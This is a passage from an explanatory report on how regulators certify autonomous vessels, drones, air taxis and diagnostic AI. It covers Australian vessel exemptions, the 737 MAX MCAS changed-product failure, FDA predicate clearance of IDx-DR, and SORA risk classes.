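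The law's definitions were part of the reason. The law defines crew as people "on board", and AMSA did not accept a person supervising from shore as meeting the minimum crewing requirement, even for a boat under 12 metres that needed only one person. The law's broad definition of a vessel also covered one-metre submersibles used for research. AMSA exempted these because they posed very little risk, but the exemptions still took time and money.

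Owners who were testing boats had the most difficulty. They needed several exemptions or approvals but had no coherent set of requirements to work from. A boat might exist for only six months before the next version replaced it, so a four-month approval would leave the owner two months to use it. The old system assumed that a vessel would stay in service for years or decades, which would make one survey worth the trouble.

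AMSA could not exempt these boats without considering their safety, because the law forbids an exemption that would jeopardise it. Without an approved alternative standard, AMSA and the owner had to work out suitable requirements each time. The accredited surveyors who would normally check a boat generally lacked the skills to assess its software. An owner could therefore pay for a survey and still have no good evidence about whether the boat would avoid a kayak.

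Horne recommended letting AMSA decide through its own orders which vessels need certificates and how owners can show compliance. She also asked the review to consider a separate regulator for autonomous systems. AMSA still uses exemptions, as its guidance for crewless boats under 12 metres shows. An exemption can be quick if AMSA has seen many similar boats, so the number of exemptions matters less than whether AMSA has to assess each boat from scratch.

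#### A warship with no sailors

Australian law leaves defence vessels to the defence authorities, but its definition of a warship requires the vessel to be "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". A crewless prototype that a company builds and tests for the navy does not meet this definition, so it falls under civil law until the navy takes it over. The company may then have to satisfy the defence authorities as well.

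Civil law requires certificates unless the owner obtains an exemption, while the defence system lets the manager responsible for a vessel propose the standards it should meet. The two regimes may also accept different risks, because a navy can decide that a mission is worth a danger that a harbour authority would not allow. Both can use measurements of how far away the boat detects a kayak, but a military judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is not much help to the civil authority.

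### A passenger aircraft with one certificate

EHang's EH216-S carries two passengers and no pilot. China had no standards for such an aircraft, so the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) wrote special conditions for it and issued them in February 2022. They covered the data link and the ground control station as well as the usual subjects, such as structure and propulsion. The CAAC gave the EH216-S a type certificate in October 2023, the first for an aircraft of its kind.

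EHang reported more than 40,000 test flights. The aircraft can fly for about 25 minutes, so those flights total at most about 17,000 hours. If no flight had a serious failure and the design never changed, they would show with 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less than once in 5,600 hours. Repeating all 40,000 flights for another authority would improve this to about once in 11,000 hours. EASA's planned target for air taxis over cities is once in a billion hours, so flight testing could supply only a tiny part of the evidence, and the rest would have to come from design analysis, laboratory tests and development records.

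A second authority would therefore gain more from access to those records than from repeating the flights. EHang has flown the aircraft in other countries, including Japan and Brazil, under permission for trials. Such permission falls far short of accepting the Chinese certificate. The FAA had not certified any eVTOL air taxi by 1 December 2026, so it had not accepted the EH216-S for ordinary passenger service.

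Even friendly authorities have not settled how to accept each other's evidence about novel aircraft. Commenting on the Wingcopter criteria, EASA asked how a reliability test of the whole aircraft would allow other countries to validate the design under existing agreements. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that it would be speculative to comment because authorities were still developing general standards for drones. Authorities that fully trust each other's staff can still be unable to use each other's results if they were trying to establish different things.

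### What is new each time

The sources of repetition differ in how much they change the machine or its use:

| Reason to test again | What may have changed | What can often carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A new variant | Weight, balance, handling, the view from the sensors | Evidence about identical parts |
| A new software version | Any decision that the software makes | Hours on the motors, batteries and airframe |
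| A new operator | Maintenance, training, routes | Evidence about the design |
| A new country | Weather, obstacles, radio conditions, legal requirements | Results from similar conditions |
| Civil approval after military approval, or the reverse | The use and the acceptable risk | Measured performance |

A type certificate is meant to prevent one of these repetitions. The manufacturer tests the design so that operators who buy copies don't have to. The FAA certifies the drone itself and approves each operator's flights separately, so a hundred operators might each apply for approval but rely on one set of flight tests. Australia's exemptions put more of the work on each owner. But the certificate's advantage depends on a stable design, and autonomous machines tend to change much faster than airliners.

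Software is the hardest case. If a manufacturer updated its drone every month and had to fly 3,000 hours for each version, a fleet of three test drones would finish testing a version about three months after the next one was due. Twelve drones could keep up, but only by testing continuously. The manufacturer could also hold back improvements until it had enough to justify a new test, but that might leave a known fault in service for months.

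### The price of a test and the price of a drone

As an invented example, suppose a drone costs $20,000 and an hour of test flying costs $200, including staff, batteries and data analysis. A 3,000-hour test would cost $600,000, as much as 30 drones. If the manufacturer sold 1,000 drones before the next full test, the test would add $600 to the cost of each, or 3 percent of the price. If it sold only ten, the test would add $60,000 to each, three times the price.

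Whether a maker can afford testing therefore depends on how the cost compares with the value of all the machines it sells before the next required test. Airliner programmes can afford very expensive certification because they spread the cost over many expensive aircraft whose designs change slowly. A survey-boat maker that builds two of each version can spread it over only those two boats. Making the target ten times stricter would raise the cost of the drone test to $6 million, and even the company selling 1,000 drones would have to add $6,000 to the price of each.

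Cheap machines are easier to test in some ways. A company can fly many small drones at once, stop their motors in mid-air and replace the ones that crash, which it would not do with airliners. But a machine's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A $20,000 drone that falls on a pedestrian is as dangerous as a $200,000 drone of the same weight and speed. If an adequate test would cost more than the whole production run is worth, that is a good reason to look for cheaper evidence or a safer way to use the machine, but it is not evidence that the machine is safe enough without the test.

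### Is regulation the barrier?

Some engineers think the rules get too much of the blame. In *Is Regulation really the barrier?*, Payne, Pearson and Stehr compare commercial shipping in Britain with the Ministry of Defence, whose vessels use the same sea. They conclude that regulation isn't really the barrier, and that regulators and industry share responsibility for the problem. Two of the three have worked for maritime regulators, and all three are now safety consultants, so they know both sides of an application.

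They argue that rules always take longer to develop than technology, but that a good safety process can work without a detailed rule. The ministry has used a risk-based approach since 1996. An applicant starts from existing standards, which reflect lessons from past accidents, then assesses anything new from first principles. Commercial shipping also has some risk-based routes, but many people in the industry struggle to use them. They are used to following specific rules, such as a minimum guardrail height of 1,000 millimetres, and now have to argue how they will stop people from falling overboard. An applicant who cannot make such an argument will have trouble even with a flexible regulator.

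This is persuasive about Britain, where the commercial regulator has already published a goal-based process for innovative vessels. It is less persuasive about Australia in 2022, where the statute required the certificates and AMSA could not remove that requirement by order. Horne also cited the defence system as a better approach, but concluded that the civil law should change. The defence system's success does not prove that the civil rules were not an obstacle.

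The defence approach needs a trained community with a shared view of tolerable risk, as well as flexible rules. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that the ministry has such a community but commercial shipping may not. After 28 years, the ministry still worries about keeping subjective assessments consistent. Less prescriptive rules could leave an applicant less sure how much testing will be enough.

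Secrecy is one cause of wasted effort. Because of commercial and security restrictions, little is public about what "good" looks like or which applications succeeded. The FAA also treats the details of a drone company's planned operations as proprietary. A newcomer may repeat tests that competitors have already done, or design one that a regulator has already rejected. Companies have good reasons to protect their designs, but describing a test method and its weaknesses would usually reveal much less than sharing the design.

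### When a second test is worth running

Repeating a test can find a fault that the first test missed by chance. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A second test of the same length lowers the chance of missing it both times to 14 percent. The regulator would get the same benefit by making the first test twice as long.

Testing under different conditions can be much more valuable than repeating a test under the same ones. Suppose the delivery drone hits a wire once in 50,000 flights over the new estate but once in 500 over the older town. A thousand test flights over the estate would have a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, and a second thousand would raise that to 4 percent. A thousand flights over the town would have an 86 percent chance. Tests that another country's authority requires among its own wires may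 therefore be useful, even if the manufacturer sees them as duplication.

A different tester can also help, because people who design a machine may repeat their wrong assumptions when they test it. If the developers never thought of wires, they probably left them out of both the specification and the test plan. An independent team is more likely to notice the omission if it writes its own test plan than if it uses the developers' plan.

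After a software update, engineers can start by replaying recorded sensor data from earlier flights. If the new detector misses a wire that the old one found, they learn this within minutes and without flying. But if the updated drone would turn earlier than the old one did, its cameras would then capture images that the recording does not contain. The engineers can use new flights to test those situations and the functions that the update changed. If they changed only the battery display, flying 3,000 more hours over the same streets would mostly retest parts that had not changed, such as the motors.

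## What goes wrong when a new system is wrongly treated as similar?

Skipping retests of unchanged parts is usually sensible if they still do the same job. On the 737 MAX, Boeing kept a type of sensor from the previous 737 but gave it a different job, feeding readings to new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. False readings set off MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

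MCAS was an automatic function on the MAX, an aircraft flown by two pilots. We can therefore learn from the crashes how a claim of similarity can fail, but little about full autonomy.

### Changing an aircraft that already has a certificate

Airworthiness rules have become stricter since the FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, but a changed design does not always have to meet the latest rules in full. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) summarises the two regulations that apply. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that it calls for a "substantially complete investigation" of compliance. Otherwise the manufacturer can amend the old certificate, and only the change and the areas it affects must meet the latest rules. Even there, older rules can apply if the FAA finds that the change is not significant,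 or that meeting the latest rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as the fourth generation of the 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 under a mix of rules from 1967 and later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an inquiry by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that FAA staff had no doubt the MAX qualified as a derivative.

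Boeing also argued that similarity itself improved safety. It asked for exceptions to newer rules, including the one on cockpit alerts, partly because differences between the old and new models might confuse pilots who flew both. This argument depends on pilots knowing the old model, but Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on one of the crashed flights had gone straight to the MAX.

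### A small function that grew

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this. It lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

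MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a single sensor showed too high an angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The pilots could stop or reverse its commands with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

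Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to "a much more aggressive" one.

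Boeing did not keep its paperwork up to date with this growth. Its safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values. Revision D added the low speeds, and the MAX entered service with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions, because Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. After extending MCAS to low speeds, Boeing asked pilots to re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator, and they left the severity rating unchanged. But according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing never submitted certification documents to the FAA on the modifications, including the large increase in how far MCAS could lower the nose.

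### The sensor that had not changed

The 737 MAX used the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737. Because adding MCAS did not change the sensors, they counted as unaffected under the changed-product rule, and Boeing did not have to reassess them. But MCAS used their readings, so a false reading that could produce misleading warnings on the older aircraft could also move the stabilizer on the MAX. Asking what each unchanged part could now cause would have quickly revealed this danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certifiers look at "areas affecting a change" as well as areas affected by one.

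An existing analysis of combined failures might have caught the problem, but for the angle-of-attack sensors Boeing had analysed only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. MCAS left the worst case unchanged but made a milder failure, a single false reading, much more dangerous.

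Losing one sensor is milder than losing both, and it is also far more common. In an invented example, two sensors each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of failing on a flight. One or the other will fail about once in 50,000 flights, but both will fail together only once in 10 billion.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS itself "new or novel", partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The reviewers thought Boeing should have presented it to the FAA as novel, because its function and implementation on the MAX differed in important ways. The tanker's version also used only the high-speed values, so any record it had was for a less powerful function than the one on the MAX.

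### Four seconds to respond

MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved a little over one degree. On the flights that crashed, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough at that rate to move the stabilizer about two and a half degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to notice a failure and three to react. But test pilots know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.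 Yet manufacturers had to justify the time they assumed a pilot needed to notice a failure only if it was shorter than one second.

Boeing tested pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but it did not simulate a false sensor reading, the most likely cause. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots saw a trim wheel turning and felt the controls grow heavy. A false sensor reading would also have set off alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment covered this combination. Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it assumed pilots would recognise it and follow a known procedure.

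Boeing rated a more serious MCAS failure "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this limit partly by multiplying the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. The system itself could then have a failure probability of up to one in 10,000. The reviewers thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight, so Boeing had reused a figure intended for another purpose, as well as the assumptions.

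### The two flights

The first warning came on a flight that landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX, according to a staff report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew used the cutout switches to turn off electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain's written report listed several warnings but omitted the crew's use of the switches, which had saved the aircraft.

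The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it every time except the last few. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The flight data suggest this crew used the switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS moved the stabilizer once more. All 157 people on board died, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

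The crews on the three flights responded differently, and none responded as the safety assessment had assumed. It would have helped to ask beforehand what else the pilots would see and hear when the analysis relied on them. Boeing could have found out by feeding a false reading into the simulator.

### How far was the rule to blame?

Boeing and the FAA followed the changed-product rule when certifying the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. The guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the crew as "substantial".

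However, requiring a new certificate might not have prevented the crashes. The four-second assumption came from guidance that also applied to new designs. The MAX already had to meet the latest version of the FAA's main rule on system safety, although the reviewers called the guidance for that rule "geriatric".

The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to challenge Boeing's analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* describes a "significant misunderstanding" of the software. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, several FAA engineers first got a full picture of it in a review that began in January 2019, after the first crash. By then, the FAA had handed approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. An FAA office of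 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees. The reviewers believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Treating the 737 MAX as similar to the previous 737 did damage because it determined where people looked. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the earlier aircraft, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Applying for certification as a new type would have made it more natural to examine the sensor, software, alerts and crew together.

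### What changed afterwards

The FAA's review of the MAX (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. The redesigned software compares both sensors, and Insurance Journal (2020) reported that it no longer operates repeatedly.

Reforming the rule has taken longer. A 2020 law required the FAA to reconsider it, and in 2024 the agency set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to advise it. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) would add a change "from manned to autonomous or unmanned operation" to the examples of changes that can invalidate the assumptions behind a certificate. The FAA would then treat such a change as significant and normally apply the latest rules to everything the change affected.

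A significant change does not necessarily require a new certificate. The committee would require one only if the change were so large that nearly all the existing evidence of compliance had to be re-established. One of its examples is replacing four wing-mounted engines with two. An airliner could therefore legally remain a version of the old type if its manufacturer removed the pilots but kept the wings and engines.

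The committee also proposes sorting every part and function of a changed aircraft into four groups: directly affected, indirectly affected, undetermined and unaffected. Anything the manufacturer failed to resolve would count as affected, which is a sensible default. Sorting alone might not have caught the sensor on the MAX, because the committee defines an indirectly affected part as one whose operating conditions have changed, and the air flowed past the sensor exactly as before. Only the consequences of a false reading had changed. A further step would probably have caught it, by requiring the manufacturer to widen the affected area for rules that apply to the whole aircraft, such as the one on system safety.

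The FAA could stop small changes from accumulating unnoticed by comparing each new version with a fixed "reference type design", an earlier version that met one consistent set of rules throughout. The committee does not generally favour this idea but describes how it could work. A manufacturer could have a newer version accepted as a reference only after showing that the whole aircraft complied.

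### Equivalent to the last one

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing them with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence", meaning that the new device has the same intended use and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology is different, the manufacturer also needs data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A cleared device can then become the predicate for another, so the reference for comparison is not fixed.

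Even if each new system is fairly judged similar to the one before it, the last can differ greatly from the first. Suppose that a diagnostic device finds 90 percent of cases, and that reviewers accept each successor if its detection rate is at most two percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The fifth successor could find only 80 percent of cases, although every device passed review. Comparing it with the first device would reveal the ten-point gap. The intended use can also change gradually, for example from sorting images for a specialist to marking suspicious areas for a general doctor in a hurry.

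Defenders of equivalence argue that most new devices are small improvements on old ones. If a company fits a better battery to a blood-pressure monitor, a new clinical trial would cost a great deal, delay the improvement and teach doctors almost nothing. Small manufacturers might not be able to afford the trial. Defenders also point out that serious recalls are rare compared with the number of devices cleared.

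Recall rates are weaker evidence of safety for diagnostic software than for a pump or an implant. People notice immediately when a pump stops, but a patient whom software wrongly declares healthy may never connect a later illness with the test. A low recall rate could therefore mean that the software makes few mistakes or that few people notice them.

### A device with no predicate

Nobody claimed that IDx-DR, the software for detecting diabetic eye disease, was similar to an earlier device. The claim would have been easy to make, because eye clinics had for years used retinal cameras and software for storing and viewing the same kind of images. But an image viewer would have been a false predicate, because a clinician had always interpreted the images, whereas IDx-DR itself tells the doctor either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA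 Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that it was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The FDA instead used its De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low to moderate risk, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018). The applicant needs no predicate but must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for the new type. The FDA received the request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. Three months is quick for a device with no predecessor, though the company had already run the trial.

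The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff at each site took the images for IDx-DR, and experts at an independent reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 patients with results that could be analysed, 198 had more than mild disease:

| | Software: refer | Software: test again in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198) | 173 | 25 |
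| No more than mild disease (621) | 65 | 556 |

The software found 87.4 percent of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of the others. Only 198 patients had the disease, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure is roughly 82 to 92 percent.

That is imprecise, but it is far better evidence than most autonomous machines could get from 900 trials. About a quarter of the patients had the disease, so the software had many chances to miss it, and the reading centre could establish the right answer for each patient. The task was also narrow. The software looked for one disease in one type of image, and its result had no effect until a doctor acted on it. A delivery drone's wire detector has few of these advantages, and the drone acts on its own mistakes within seconds.

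### When the newcomer becomes the predicate

The FDA's decision created a new class of device, "retinal diagnostic software", with special controls for every member. Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the regulation alongside its records of cleared devices. The main requirements are:

- software documentation based on a thorough hazard analysis, including a description of the algorithms;
- clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, which must not treat several images from one patient as independent without good reason;
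- a training programme for the people who take the images, and a test of whether the training works;
- a protocol describing how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reported that IDx-DR could now serve as the predicate for later devices of the same type. In November 2022 the FDA cleared a device in the same class from another company, AEYE Health. According to Innolitics' *K221183*, that device is meant to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. The FDA also cleared an updated version of IDx-DR in 2021, for which its maker supplied a protocol to limit the risk of changes to the algorithm, and version 2.3 in June 2022.

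These devices resemble each other much more closely than MCAS on the MAX resembled MCAS on the tanker. They examine the same kind of patient for the same disease, and no clinician has to interpret the image. Manufacturers must also supply clinical performance data for each new device. They can learn from the predicate which questions to answer, but they cannot use its record to answer those questions for the new device.

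Performance could still decline from one device to the next, because the special controls specify what to measure without setting a minimum score. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing each new device's results with IDx-DR's original results as well as those of its immediate predicate. The comparison needs care because a trial with fewer difficult cases could make a worse device look better.

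## Can the required evidence depend on the risk of the operation?

Under a risk-based approach, the amount and rigour of the required evidence depend on how much harm the operation could do. A drone that inspects fences on an empty farm could crash every week without hurting anyone, so a regulator can approve it without knowing how often it crashes. The approach suits a machine with no predecessor, because its owner can limit who is exposed to it before anyone has measured how reliable it is.

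The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of experts from aviation authorities and industry, applies this approach to drones in great detail. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. The EU adopted that version in September 2025, with some changes, through EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Later versions are expected to revise the treatment of air risk substantially, according to the website EU Drone Port.

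SORA is for drone flights that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but, unlike passenger flights, do not need full certification. JARUS does not automatically credit these flights with the safety data from the many drones in the open category, because the operating environment is different and probably riskier.

The safety target, however, comes from older aircraft. Drones should kill fewer than one uninvolved person on the ground per million flight hours, so that they pose no more risk to such people than crewed aviation does. The target excludes people on board, which avoids the mistake of copying an accident rate that mostly reflects the deaths of pilots and passengers.

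### From population to assurance level

The applicant describes where the drone will fly and adds a buffer around that area where it might come down. In the simplest case, the buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum height. The most densely populated part of the whole area then determines the ground risk class, together with the drone's size and top speed. For smaller drones the classes are:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
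|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The applicant can lower the class with mitigations, by roughly one point for each tenfold reduction in risk. Having people under roofs lowers it by one or two points, as does restricting where and when the drone flies. Observing the ground during the flight lowers it by one. A parachute, or anything else that softens the impact, can lower it by one or two. If the class is still above 7, the operation needs full certification.

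SORA then grades the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft from a, where such aircraft are extremely rare, to d, where they are common or hard to avoid. If nobody is watching the sky around the drone, the applicant must provide another way to avoid crewed aircraft in every class except a. In class b, a simple system that detects traffic and makes the drone descend quickly may be enough.

The two classes together determine the "specific assurance and integrity level", or SAIL:

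| Air risk class | Ground risk 1 or 2 | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Each level corresponds to an assumed limit on how often the operator loses control of the drone, and any crash counts as a loss of control. According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, the operator should lose control less than once in 100 flight hours at level II, and each further level makes the limit ten times stricter. The target is at most one death per million hours. At level III, where the limit is one loss of control in 1,000 hours, meeting that target means at most one loss in 1,000 may kill somebody. At level V the limit is one in 100,000 hours, so up to one loss in ten may be fatal.

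The level also sets how strong the proof must be for each of 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and design. For low assurance, the applicant declares that the drone or operation meets the objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, usually from tests or past operations, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check it. Authorities can ask for more. For example, the CAA's *OSO 5*, on system safety, requires applicants to provide evidence with their declaration even for low assurance.

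Good performance cannot make up for weak evidence. If the applicant's own word is the only evidence that a parachute is excellent, the parachute receives a low rating and the applicant gets no reduction in ground risk for it.

### One drone over a farm and a suburb

Suppose the delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second, and flies at up to 120 metres, out of its pilot's sight. Its operator wants to serve an area of small farms and a suburb of family homes, both outside controlled airspace. With no mitigations, the EU's version of the tables gives:

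| | Small farms | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| People per km² | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | III | V |
| Objectives needing high proof | 1 | 15 |
| Objectives needing medium proof | 9 | 2 |
| Objectives needing low proof | 6 | 0 |
| Objectives needing no proof | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence that the design can cope with bad weather | Designer's statement of compliance, or 3,000 test hours | Type certificate from EASA |

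The drone is the same in both columns, but it needs a type certificate to fly over the suburb. The first two drones to earn a type certificate in the United States each took four years to do so. At level IV, the drone would instead need a design verification report from EASA, which is less demanding.

The operator can avoid the type certificate by reducing the harm a crash could do. If most people in the suburb are under solid roofs, the ground risk class falls to 5 and the level to IV. A parachute with medium proof lowers the class to 4, but the air risk keeps the level at IV. To reach level III, the operator could post observers to keep the drone and the surrounding sky in view at all times, which lowers the air risk to b. The suburban flights would then need the same level of proof as the farm flights, plus evidence about the roofs, the parachute and the observers.

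The applicant must also consider people outside the planned area, in case the drone flies away. For this drone, the neighbouring area extends 5.4 kilometres, the distance it can fly in three minutes at top speed. If that area is very crowded, SORA can require a design in which no single failure lets the drone leave the buffer. One solution is an independent device that ends the flight at the boundary. Testing whether such a device cuts the motors is much easier than testing whether the main software makes good decisions.

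EASA's version also lets an operator rely on test flying for some objectives. The minimum is 30 hours at level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III, all without a failure. The usual formula gives these figures at 95 percent confidence for the assumed loss-of-control rates. The tests must cover the full range of conditions in which the operator intends to fly, with the same procedures, training and maintenance.

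EASA does not consider this route feasible from level IV upwards, where the formula requires 30,000 hours. A small manufacturer could hardly fly that many, but a large delivery company probably could, if the number of hours were the only obstacle. A fleet of 100 drones flying eight hours a day would finish in just over five weeks.

Flight hours from ordinary service can also count as evidence. In EASA's example, an operator with level II approval over areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre may move to level III over areas of up to 5,000 after flying 3,000 hours without losing control. The operator must show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that tests or analysis have dealt with any that it does bring. Authorities may also let operators pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent, which would prevent some of the repeated testing that drone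 companies complain about.

Authorities that share a method can still require different evidence. For example, one objective is that components essential to safety meet an airworthiness design standard. At level IV, JARUS recommends a low level of proof for this objective, while EASA recommends a medium level.

### Declarations instead of certificates

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would limit operations according to the population density below. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, the manufacturer would declare that the drone meets industry standards that the FAA accepts. One declaration could cover every operator who buys the model, and the FAA would no longer have to write criteria for each design.

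A declaration of compliance is only as good as the standard it refers to. Standards for batteries and motors can be based on long experience. Engineers have much less experience with software that has to recognise an overhead wire, and a manufacturer could truthfully declare compliance with a standard that hardly tests whether the software can do so.

The public argument has been more about other aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. There would be exceptions near airports and heliports, in certain controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing rules, which give priority to less manoeuvrable aircraft. It also wants drones to detect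 and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

The proposal would make drones easier to approve, because manufacturers can test a radio receiver much more thoroughly than a camera system for spotting aircraft that aren't transmitting. But it would do so partly by shifting the job of avoiding a collision to the other pilot, who may not see a drone 2.5 metres across in time to give way. AOPA's alternative is safer if it works, but that is much harder to prove.

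The drone industry's association, AUVSI, wants the FAA to publish the rule immediately, with requirements proportional to operational risk. It argues that operators have planned around Congress's timetable. This is a reasonable complaint about delay, but it does not answer AOPA's objection. The FAA reopened public comment on right of way and broadcasting equipment in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

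Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. The rule was still under White House review the next morning, as it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). AOPA wants the FAA to publish a supplementary proposal first, which would delay the rule further.

### Military judgements of risk

A drone's SORA level depends on its size, speed and surroundings, and does not rise just because software replaces the pilot. But at level II, JARUS refers designers to extra guidance if a drone has novel or complex features and little operating experience. Britain's defence authorities give autonomy and novelty more weight when they assess crewless boats.

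Under the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), a committee decides whether a crewless craft is a vessel or a piece of equipment. Vessels must follow the international collision rules, while the ministry decides case by case whether equipment must. A vessel's risk category is high, medium or low, depending on its size, speed, autonomy, novelty, payload, area of operation and likely contact with other people. High- and medium-risk vessels need certification for their key hazards. The ministry expects more evidence for vessels that operate farther from their controllers or with less human control. A vessel's category can change when it moves from trials into service.

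Committees weigh these factors by judgement, so two committees could put the same boat in different categories. SORA's tables are more predictable for applicants, but a table with three inputs leaves out many things a committee can consider. The ministry also keeps an older requirement that a crewless vessel meet the purpose of each rule at least as well as a crewed one.

#### Approving the Triton

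A risk-based approval can be hard for another authority to reuse. The Australian air force had this problem with the MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone. The US Navy's framework allows designers to tailor airworthiness codes to the risk, which reduces costs. But Vicino's *On the Quest to be Reasonably Informed* says that Australia had neither formally recognised the US Navy as a competent designer of drones nor certified the basis of the Triton's design.

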